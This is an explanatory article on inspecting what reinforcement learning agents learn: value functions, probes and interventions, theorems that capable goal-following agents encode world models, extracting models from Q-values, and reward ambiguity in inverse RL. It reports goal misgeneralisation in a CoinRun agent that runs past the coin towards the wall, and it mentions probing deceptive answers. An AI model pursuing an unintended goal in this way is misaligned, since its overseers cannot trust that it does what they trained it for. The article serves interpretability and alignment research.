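# Inspecting the world models and values that reinforcement learning agents learn

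## What a trained agent contains and what there is to inspect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent might control a robot arm, play a video game or answer questions as a language model. A programmer writes the rule that assigns reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Nobody specifies what the network should represent about its surroundings or what it should pursue after training, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it has learned.

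*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents by whether they aim to explain a whole policy, one stretch of behaviour, or a single action. Questions about what an agent represents and what it pursues arise in all three categories. "Model" and "values" each have several meanings, so we need to define them before addressing these questions.

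### States, rewards and values

The usual formal description of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, which for a board game would be the position of every piece. The agent picks an *action* a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), the *transition probability*, and gives the agent a number, the *reward*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward that comes k steps later counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Often the agent receives only part of the state, such as the view from one camera, so it needs some memory of what came before.

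The *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, typically a network that takes in the state and puts out a probability for each action. Every policy has a *value function*. V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards to expect, on average, from starting in s and following the policy. Q(s,a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy takes over after that. For the best possible policy, the values obey the *Bellman equation*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives in this form:

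V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ]

Here R(s,a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states. A state's value is the average reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. Any other policy also has a Bellman equation, in which that policy's choices replace the maximum. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that a policy's V and Q are the unique solutions of its equations, so the environment, reward, discount and policy together fully determine the values.

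For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of four cells in a row, labeled A, B, C and G. It can step left or right, and a step left from A leaves it in A. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. From C, a step right gives the reward, so V(C) = 1. From B, the best step gives no reward and leads to C, so V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

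| Cell | Q for a step right | Q for a step left | V, best policy | V, coin-flip policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| C | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.74 |

The last column shows the values for a policy that steps left or right with equal probability. The corridor and the reward are the same as before, but the values are lower because a value function is always specific to a policy.

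*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for a deterministic maze with one goal. The best achievable value of a state is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal. The corridor's exponents are one lower because the reward for its last step is not discounted. The values therefore contain distances to the goal but not a full map, since two cells equally far from the goal have the same value. More generally, different world models can produce the same values, which researchers call value equivalence.

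### Training with and without a model

In *model-based* training, the agent first estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, then uses them to plan a policy. In *model-free* training, it learns values, or a policy, directly from experience. After each step, one common model-free rule moves V(s) slightly towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state just reached.

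Suppose all values in the corridor start at 0, the agent walks from A to G, and each nudge covers half the gap. After the first walk, only V(C) has changed, to 0.5. On the second walk, V(B) rises to 0.225, and on the third, V(A) starts to rise. The program ends up with good values for every cell but never stores the fact that a step right from B leads to C. This is why it's an open question whether a model-free agent contains a world model.

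Some model-free methods, such as Q-learning, learn only Q and act by picking the action with the highest value, so they have no policy separate from their value estimates. *Actor-critic* methods, which include the widely used algorithm PPO, separate the actor, which is the policy, from the critic, a network that estimates the value function. After each step, the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate and makes the action more likely if the outcome was better and less likely if it was worse. For example, under the coin-flip policy, an accurate critic outputs 0.52 in cell B. A step right leads to a discounted value of 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.66, which is 0.14 above the estimate. A step left comes out 0.14 below it, so the update shifts probability from left to right.

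**The critic is used only during training.** After that, the actor alone picks the actions, so deleting the critic's output would not change them. Some training schemes depend on this. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimates of the policy update remain unbiased when the critic receives privileged information about the state that is available only during training.

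The critic still matters. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that a critic with its own network biases the policy's updates in ways that make the critic's prediction task easier, which affects the data the agent collects. In a PPO agent in Procgen, a suite of randomly generated arcade games, the separate critic carried 324% more information about which internal states follow one another than a single shared network did, while the separate actor carried 96% less.

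Those numbers should worry anyone who hopes to find a rich world model in a policy network. Garcin and colleagues explain them with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and must accept or reject each one. The most compact representation that still allows perfect play has just two internal states, "accept" and "reject", and the current one gives no information about the next. A policy can be excellent at a task like this and represent almost nothing about how the environment changes. (Harder tasks may well demand more.)

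### Three things that "the agent's values" can mean

People who ask about an agent's values may have any of these in mind:

- the training reward, which is a rule in the environment's code, and of which the trained network need not hold any copy;
- the critic's estimates, which are forecasts of future reward under the current policy;
- the goals that steer the policy, meaning the outcomes it heads for, including in situations unlike those of training.

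Reward and value differ in the corridor, where a step from A to B gives a reward of 0 while V(A) is 0.81. The gap between the critic's values and the policy's goals is less obvious. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a case where reward, the critic's values and the policy's goals all differ. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

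They then compared the critic's output across 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Finally they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so a policy in line with the critic should have stopped there. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall every time it got there, in 114 cases out of 114. So the reward was for the coin, the critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the policy went right. ("Move right" is still a hypothesis that fits the behaviour. Nobody read it off the network's weights.)

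Training allows this mostly because it only tests behaviour in the training levels, where "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "keep going right" earn the same reward. In the corridor, "go to G" and "step right" are the same policy until someone moves G to the other end. The actor and the critic can also learn different proxies for the coin, because the actor's error signal is about which actions to prefer and the critic's is about how much reward to expect. Even a perfect critic would not be enough to identify the agent's goal, since a change known as potential shaping alters rewards and values but never the ranking of policies. Competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations is called goal misgeneralisation, and later work such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for training methods that make it rarer.

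### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" is at least as ambiguous as "values". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together, and adds that even a policy can count as containing an implicit model. In *World Models* (2018), an influential early use of the term, Ha and Schmidhuber designed an agent with a large network trained to model the environment and a small controller then trained to act with its help. The survey *World Models* (2026) stays close to that use, defining a world model as an internal model that predicts how the environment changes over time and how the change depends on the agent's actions. The designers of such systems know where the model is, so nobody has to search for it.

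A model-free agent isn't built with a world model, but it may learn one in training. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for deciding whether it has. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. They say the network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its *activations* (the numbers it computes internally for a given input) to the robot's state on a floor plan. The model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute that state directly from the camera image. They don't consider accurate behaviour enough, because a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, and they see little use in saying that the table has a model of the game.

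Their definition deliberately covers only the current state and leaves out the effects of actions. That omission matters a lot for agents, because information about where a robot is on a floor plan differs from information about where it will go when its left wheel turns. From here on, "world model" means information inside an agent about how states follow from earlier states and actions, whether designers built it in or training produced it. A network that represents only where things are has just part of a world model.

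### Probes, interventions and the gap between them

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the list of activations h by a table of weights W and adds a constant b. Training adjusts only W and b while the network stays frozen. Probes need correct labels to learn from. The simulator supplies millions of them for facts about a game, such as where the wall is or where the agent stands, but there is no similar source of labels for goals. This is one reason values are harder to probe for than knowledge.

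A probe's high accuracy means little without baselines. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the main ones. In a control task, the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains a second probe on those. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*, and a small difference suggests that the accuracy may come from the probe's own ability to learn rather than from what the network represents. Another baseline is the same probe trained on random representations. The condition that Li and colleagues set for a learned model suggests one more, a probe on the raw input. Suppose the input in the corridor is four numbers, with a 1 for the agent's cell and 0 for the others. The weights 3, 2, 1 and 0 then give the distance to G directly, so finding that distance in a hidden layer is no evidence that training put it there. Barez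 and colleagues also recommend simple probes where possible, because a flexible enough probe can compute a fact that the network never represented.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to test whether they cause a behaviour. Researchers mostly do this to activations in one of these ways:

- *Ablating* removes information. If a probe has found a direction w, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. Worse performance suggests that the information mattered. Unchanged performance proves little, since the network may hold a second copy, and the removal can also damage neighbouring information.
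- *Replacing*, or patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another that differs in the fact of interest. If the output shifts towards what the first input would have produced, the network uses what the researcher copied. The result depends on choosing the right layer and position.
- *Adding*, or steering, pushes h along a chosen direction, often the difference between the average activations in two kinds of situation. A direction that works on one set of inputs may fail on another, and a push can disturb several features at once. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence and not as an explanation of the mechanism.

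Researchers need both tools because **decoding a fact from a network does not show that the network uses it**. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or may only correlate with what drives the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this mismatch and its reverse in image networks trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into separate features in a test of truthful and deceptive answers, then intervened on groups of those features alongside random controls. Many features with a large weight in the probe worked mainly as readouts, with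 little sign that they drove behaviour.

This mistake is especially easy to make with actor-critic agents. In many of them, the actor and the critic share most of their layers, and training the critic puts information about value into those layers whether or not the actor's output depends on it. A probe for value will therefore probably succeed. To learn whether the policy uses that information, a researcher has to alter the information and see whether the agent acts differently.

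## Proofs that capable agents encode a model of their world

Probes and interventions require access to a network's activations, and they examine one network at a time. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that any agent with certain abilities must contain a world model, whatever its architecture or training. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because the world can serve as its own best model. The later success of model-free agents seemed to support him.

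Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to follow enough different multi-step instructions must encode the transition probabilities of its environment. A researcher can work out these probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a Markov decision process without the reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and an agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. The agent sees the full state and picks its actions without randomness.

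The agent receives a goal as an extra input instead of a reward, so the same policy can act on many instructions. The simplest goals name some states or actions and specify whether they should occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and a goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so a competent robot's choice reveals something about those probabilities.

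The agent can be imperfect as long as it satisfies a *regret bound*, which requires its chance of success on every goal up to depth n to be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

### How choices between goals reveal probabilities

Suppose we want to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. The proof uses a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways:

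- open with action a, then return to s and take action a there ten times, arriving in s′ *at most* k times;
- open with some other action b, then carry out the same ten trials, arriving in s′ *more than* k times.

The opening action commits the agent to one alternative before any trial. After that, skill hardly matters, because the agent can always get back to s eventually and what happens there depends only on p. The number of arrivals follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin, so a perfect agent opens with action a whenever "at most k" is the more likely outcome. The researcher raises k one step at a time and notes where the opening action switches from b to a. The switch happens at the median number of arrivals, which is close to 10p.

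If p is 0.7, for example, the chance of at most 6 arrivals is 0.35 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of about 0.7 for p. An imperfect agent can't differ much from this. If it chose "more than 7", its chance of success would be 0.38 instead of 0.62, which breaks the regret bound unless δ is at least 0.38.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a full model of the environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of each transition probability P satisfies

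|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where n is the greatest depth for which the regret bound holds. (Ten trials need a depth of 21, because each trial takes two sub-goals and the opening action is one more.) For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 gives an error of at most 0.075. With δ = 0.9 and n = 1,001 the limit is about the same, at 0.071. So even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must encode a good model, provided it manages this for long enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term in δ/√n and a term in 1/n.

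The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the permitted error for the agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is 0.0047, almost five times P. The agent could treat such events as impossible and still satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee that a model extracted from the agent will show rare accidents.

Unlike probing, this procedure works without access to the network's activations. It also involves no trained classifier, which removes any doubt about whether the model was in the classifier rather than the agent. The procedure establishes more than Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", which people often cite for the same purpose. Richens and colleagues explain that this theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which could be one that takes the same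 action in every state.

### Which agents escape the theorem

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove this by considering environments in which every action has the same effects. There, any choice is optimal for a next-step goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An optimal agent's choices therefore can't be used to rule out any value between 0 and 1 for the probability of any given transition.

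The theorem also leaves out agents that don't take goals as input. The CoinRun agent from the previous section has one task and accepts no instructions, so its goal can't be varied. It could play very well without meeting the theorem's conditions, as could most agents that learn a single game.

Finally, an agent that accepts instructions and is competent at ordinary tasks might still do badly on the unusual goals in the proof. The proof requires only a small subset of all possible goals, but each is elaborate. The goal with ten trials, written out as alternatives, lists 1,024 different sequences of arrivals and misses.

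Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents that break the regret bound. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals. Even so, with the deepest queries, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least experience and 0.031 for those with the most.

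The agents in this experiment were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and then planned with them. The result therefore confirms that the procedure can recover a known model from an agent's choices alone, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent would acquire one. For the least experienced agents, raising the query depth from 50 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.157 to 0.155, presumably because the deeper queries just recovered the agents' own mistaken models more precisely.

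### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and sees the full state.

It is harder to infer p from an agent that acts randomly. An agent that chose its opening action by tossing a fair coin would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would carry no information about p. The proof for random policies therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. The researcher then checks which opening action is more probable. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound on it is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

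The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. An agent that acts at random will eventually take action a in s as many times as the goal requires, and each time the environment moves to s′ with probability p. Only the first action requires any information about the environment. The agent may even achieve its goal without receiving any sign that it has.

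Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on defining goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, and all states looked alike, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for slowness. I think this extension shows that the original theorem applies widely but demands little of the agent, which needs good estimates of the odds but not the ability to navigate.

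Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each gives the agent a choice of only two sequences, a run of arrivals in s′ or a run of misses. Suppose p, the chance of an arrival, is 0.3. A perfect agent will choose three misses in a row (0.343) over one arrival, but one arrival over four misses in a row (0.240). Those two choices show that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original bound. This answers much of the complaint about elaborate instructions, although the agent still has to weigh long runs of chance events.

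### From values back to transitions

Many agents compute Q-values, which carry more information than choices do. In the corridor from the previous section, the Q-value for a step left from B is 0.729. That step earns no reward, so the value of the next cell must be 0.729 / 0.9 = 0.81. Only A has this value, so a step left from B leads to A. Repeating this calculation for every other entry in the table recovers the whole map.

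It works because no two cells in the corridor have the same value. In a maze, two different world models can be value equivalent. Suppose an east square and a west square are both one step from the exit. A world model in which the action "forward" leads to the east square then produces exactly the same values as one in which it leads to the west square, so the values cannot be used to tell the two models apart.

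Letcher and colleagues get around this problem by studying agents that learn values for several goals, since squares equally far from one exit are often at different distances from another. Let r(s′,g) be the reward for arriving in state s′ when the goal is g, and let V(s′,g) be the value of s′ for that goal. Arriving in s′ is then worth

M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γ · V(s′,g)

and the Bellman equation for the agent's policy becomes

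Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · M(s′,g)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. There is one such equation for each goal, and they all contain the same transition probabilities. If M is a table with a row for each goal and a column for each state, P is the list of probabilities for one state and action, and Q is the list of that action's Q-values, the equations combine into

MP = Q

The agent supplies Q, and averaging Q over the policy's actions gives V. The researcher knows r and γ, so P is the only unknown.

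Now suppose "forward" leads to the east square with probability P and to the west square with probability 1 − P. Both squares are one step from a red exit, so for that goal M = (0.9, 0.9). The equation is 0.9P + 0.9(1 − P) = 0.9, which is true for every P. For a blue exit, which is easier to reach from the east square, M = (0.9, 0.5) and the agent's Q-value for "forward" is 0.78. The equation is then 0.9P + 0.5(1 − P) = 0.78, so 0.4P = 0.28 and P = 0.7.

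The blue exit alone would have been enough here, because there are only two possible next squares and their probabilities add up to 1. More generally, Letcher and colleagues prove that when each action has at most N possible outcomes and the researcher knows which they are, N − 1 goals are enough for almost all rewards. If the researcher doesn't know, 2N − 1 goals are enough.

Errors in the values carry over to the model, so a goal is more useful the further apart its values for the possible outcomes are. If the agent's Q-value had been 0.80 instead of 0.78, P would have come out as 0.75. If M had been (0.9, 0.86), the same error of 0.02 would have moved P by 0.5.

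### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues call their extraction method *P-learning*, because it reverses Q-learning. Q-learning adjusts values until they fit the environment, whereas P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them. In its simplest form, it starts with a guess for P and repeats the update

P ← P − α · Mᵀ(MP − Q)

where α is the step size and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped.

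In the maze, with both exits and an initial guess of (0.5, 0.5) for P, MP is (0.9, 0.7) and Q is (0.9, 0.78). The guess gives the right value for the red exit, but its value for the blue exit is 0.08 too low. With α = 0.5, the first update changes P to (0.536, 0.52), raising the east square's probability more because that square is worth more for the blue goal. These numbers add up to more than 1 because the simple update doesn't keep P a valid set of probabilities at every step, though a variant corrects this after each one. A few hundred more updates bring P to (0.7, 0.3). With the red exit alone, MP equals Q from the start, so P stays at the initial guess.

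The paper's convergence theorem covers both cases. If α is small enough, the updates converge to

P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here P₀ is the guess, I is the identity matrix, and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, the closest thing M has to an inverse. The values determine the term M⁺Q, and the other term is the part of the guess that they cannot correct. If M has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, that other term is zero and every guess leads to the same model. If the Q-values are also exact, that model is the true one.

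The number of goals required depends mostly on whether the environment is deterministic or stochastic. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a single goal is enough for almost every reward function, as it was in the corridor. Mazes that reward only the exit are among the exceptions, but adding a little random noise to the rewards breaks the ties. In a stochastic environment, the general guarantee requires as many goals as states.

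Training with several policies or discount factors can't replace training with several goals. Suppose an action leads to one of three end states, each with probability 1/3, that give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at every step forever. Changing the probabilities to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 leaves the average reward at 1, so every Q-value stays the same for every policy and discount factor. This restriction matters because many agents learn from only one reward function.

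The paper also shows that with at least as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values determines a unique best-fitting model, including the Q-values of a half-trained agent. Extracting a unique model from an agent is therefore not evidence that the agent has learned anything unless the model also matches the environment.

### How accurate the extracted models are

Letcher and colleagues first tested this in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They trained agents on different numbers of goals, extracted a model from each agent, and used the model to plan routes to new goals that also required avoiding unsafe cells.

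| Version of FourRooms | Effect of a move | Training goals that sufficed | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always as chosen | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | As chosen half the time, otherwise turned 90° to either side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As chosen, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

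The extraction had some help in two of these. The deterministic version used noisy rewards to break ties. In the windy version, the researchers specified which squares were within reach, so the method had to find only 5 probabilities for each move instead of 68. The teleporting result is the most impressive, since the general guarantee would need 68 goals.

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, whose state consists of continuous angles and velocities. The theory for rewards like Reacher's requires infinitely many goals. Letcher and colleagues used four, each a position for the fingertip, and extracted a model with a normalised error of 0.00012. The Q-values were poor, with an error of 0.57. A likely explanation is that P-learning relies on each Q-value being consistent with the values one step later, and training can make them consistent while they are still far from the truth overall.

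Some of the low error may also come from the method, because the extracted model starts out predicting that the state hardly changes, which is roughly right for one short step of a physical arm. The planning results are stronger evidence, because a model in which nothing moves would be useless for planning. Policies computed using only the extracted model were close to optimal for three new goals in the real simulator. One of these goals was to reach a particular joint velocity, although none of the training goals involved velocity.

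The researchers then trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten times each. Agents that performed better had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. This doesn't show that better models caused the better performance, because larger networks may estimate values more accurately, which would improve both.

A test in MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, gives some evidence about how an agent's knowledge relates to its values. One agent trained on four positions and another on four velocities. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. They may be right, but the two models also had nearly the same errors, which could come from using the same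 extraction method for both.

### Models that can be extracted and models that are used

**An agent may not use the model that researchers can extract from it.** The Q-values of the teleporting FourRooms agent could be copied into a plain table of 5,440 entries (68 cells × 4 actions × 20 goals). A program could then act by looking up the four entries for its current cell and goal and picking the action with the highest value. P-learning would extract the same accurate model from this table as from the network, including the teleports, even though the program never works out where a move leads. Extraction can establish only that the entries mathematically determine the model.

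Reacher illustrates the same point. The agent had no way to pursue a velocity goal. The researchers' planning algorithm pursued it using information from the agent's Q-values, so the new ability belongs to the agent and the algorithm together. This still matters in practice, because anyone with access to the Q-values could use them for purposes that the training never covered.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent plans with its model. But they conclude that the network's activations must encode the model, because the activations determine the policy. This is true of the activations across all the queries taken together. For any single query, the network only has to determine whether "at most k" is more likely than "more than k", so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe could find p itself at any one moment.

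They also warn against using interventions to define a world model. Expecting an agent to behave sensibly after someone alters its internal model comes close to assuming that it has a causal model, which risks circular reasoning. The objection to the definition is fair, but interventions can still test whether a particular representation affects a particular action. Evidence that an agent uses a representation has to come from inside the network, as with the transition knowledge that researchers have found in the weights of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

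### What happens when the goals are wrong

Both methods take the agent's goals or rewards as known. Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model. The methods here work out a model from a goal and either a policy or its values.

If the researcher is wrong about the agent's goal, the world model they recover will therefore be wrong too. Suppose the agent in the maze with the blue exit had received an extra reward of 0.1 during training for entering the west square, and the researcher didn't know. The true M would be (0.9, 0.6), and the agent's Q-value would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Using M = (0.9, 0.5), the researcher would calculate a probability of 0.775 instead of 0.7, with no sign of an error.

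This is usually a small worry for Q-values, because they estimate a reward that programmers wrote down. It's a bigger one for policies, which may pursue something other than what their training rewarded. In an extreme case, an agent ignores its instructions and always starts with action b. The procedure of Richens and colleagues would then assign a probability close to 1 to every transition, but this error would be easy to notice because the probabilities would add up to far more than 1. A subtler gap between the goal an agent receives and the goal it pursues could produce a believable but false model. If the goals are also unknown, many combinations of goals and models fit the same behaviour.

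## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards and values

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms in 2000, but economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Most applications concern people. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest application, a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

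The main obstacle to using the method to find out what a trained agent pursues is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A researcher can record the agent for as long as they like, but more recordings don't remove this obstacle. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under it. Ruling out that reward still leaves infinitely many others that fit what the agent does.

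### Potential shaping

Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its *potential*, with Φ = 0 for states that end the episode. Then change the reward for every step from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. To see what it does to values, add up the extra terms along an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

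The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens to every later potential. Only −Φ(s₀) is left. (If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the final term to zero.) The total therefore changes by an amount that depends only on where the agent starts, so for every policy

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

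In the corridor from the first section, the only reward was 1 for entering G, and the values rose towards G. Now let Φ(A) = −0.19, Φ(B) = 0.4, Φ(C) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0.

| Cell | r′, step right | r′, step left | Q′, step right | Q′, step left | V (before) | V′ (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.019 | 1 | 0.919 | 0.81 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.571 | 0.5 | 0.329 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.64 | 0 | −0.19 | 1 | 0 |

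A step right is still the best action in every cell, by exactly the same margins as before (0.081, 0.171 and 0.19), even though the values now fall towards the goal and the step into G earns nothing. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent is trying to stay in A.

Because the potential can be anything, the values can be anything too. For example, setting Φ equal to V makes every value zero. The reward is then 0 for each step right and a small penalty equal to the margin for each step left. An agent could therefore act perfectly without looking ahead.

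The shape of a value function does not by itself show what an agent pursues. It is more informative when researchers know the reward, as Langosco and colleagues did with CoinRun. If they had not known it, the peak in the critic's estimates at the wall could have come from a shaping potential in the reward.

### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which changes to a reward cannot be detected from various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. Besides shaping, it covers *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards for the possible next states (S′) but keeps the action's average reward the same. In the maze from the previous section, the action "forward" led to the east square with probability 0.7 and to the west square with probability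 0.3. A reward of 1 for arriving east and 0 for arriving west averages 0.7, as does a reward of 0.7 for either square, or 0.4 for east and 1.4 for west. The first reward is higher for the east square and the last is higher for the west, but all three give the same Q-values.

| Data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Q-values | Redistribution |
| A policy that takes better actions more often, by a known formula | Redistribution and potential shaping |
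| A list of all the best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons between fragments | At least the scale of the reward as well |

Q-values determine the reward more precisely than behaviour does. A researcher who knows the transition probabilities and the discount can calculate the average reward for each action by subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state from Q(s,a). Behaviour reflects only the differences between Q-values in the same state, which shaping does not change.

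Noisy data is more informative than perfect data because how often an agent makes a mistake depends on how much worse the wrong action is. The known formula in the table is usually *Boltzmann rationality*, where the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ) and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β = 10, an agent in C steps right 87% of the time, so a researcher can work out that the two Q-values differ by 0.19. If the agent were perfect, it would step right every time, and the researcher could learn only which Q-value is larger.

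In the environment where the data came from, every reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational policy has the same best policies as the true reward, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for finding them. It can matter in a new environment. If the wind in the maze changes so that "forward" leads east with probability 0.1, the three equivalent rewards give "forward" averages of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose transition probabilities have changed, and any value you choose, some reward fits all the old data and gives the action that value as its average reward.

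That proof needs rewards that depend on where an action leads. When they depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and potential shaping is the only ambiguity left when inferring rewards from a noisy expert's behaviour, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. But shaping can then cause the problem instead. Suppose a researcher infers the shaped rewards in the corridor table and records them by cell and action, so that "left in C" is worth −0.64. Someone then tilts the floor so that a step left from C slides the agent all the way to A.

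Under the original reward, the agent should still step from C into G. Under the saved rewards, it does better to slide to A, collect 0.55 and 0.5 on the way back, and slide again, forever. From C, this is worth about 0.96, compared with 0 for entering G. If the researcher had kept the formula and recomputed the reward for the new landing cell, the slide would have earned a reward of 0.9 × (−0.19) − 1 = −1.171, and stepping into G would still have been best. Shaping is therefore harmless in any environment if its rewards are computed from the potentials of the cells where the agent actually lands, but not if they are copied from another environment.

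### Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm has to assume a rule connecting the two. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when that rule is wrong. It covers three common rules: the agent is optimal, the agent is Boltzmann-rational, or the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

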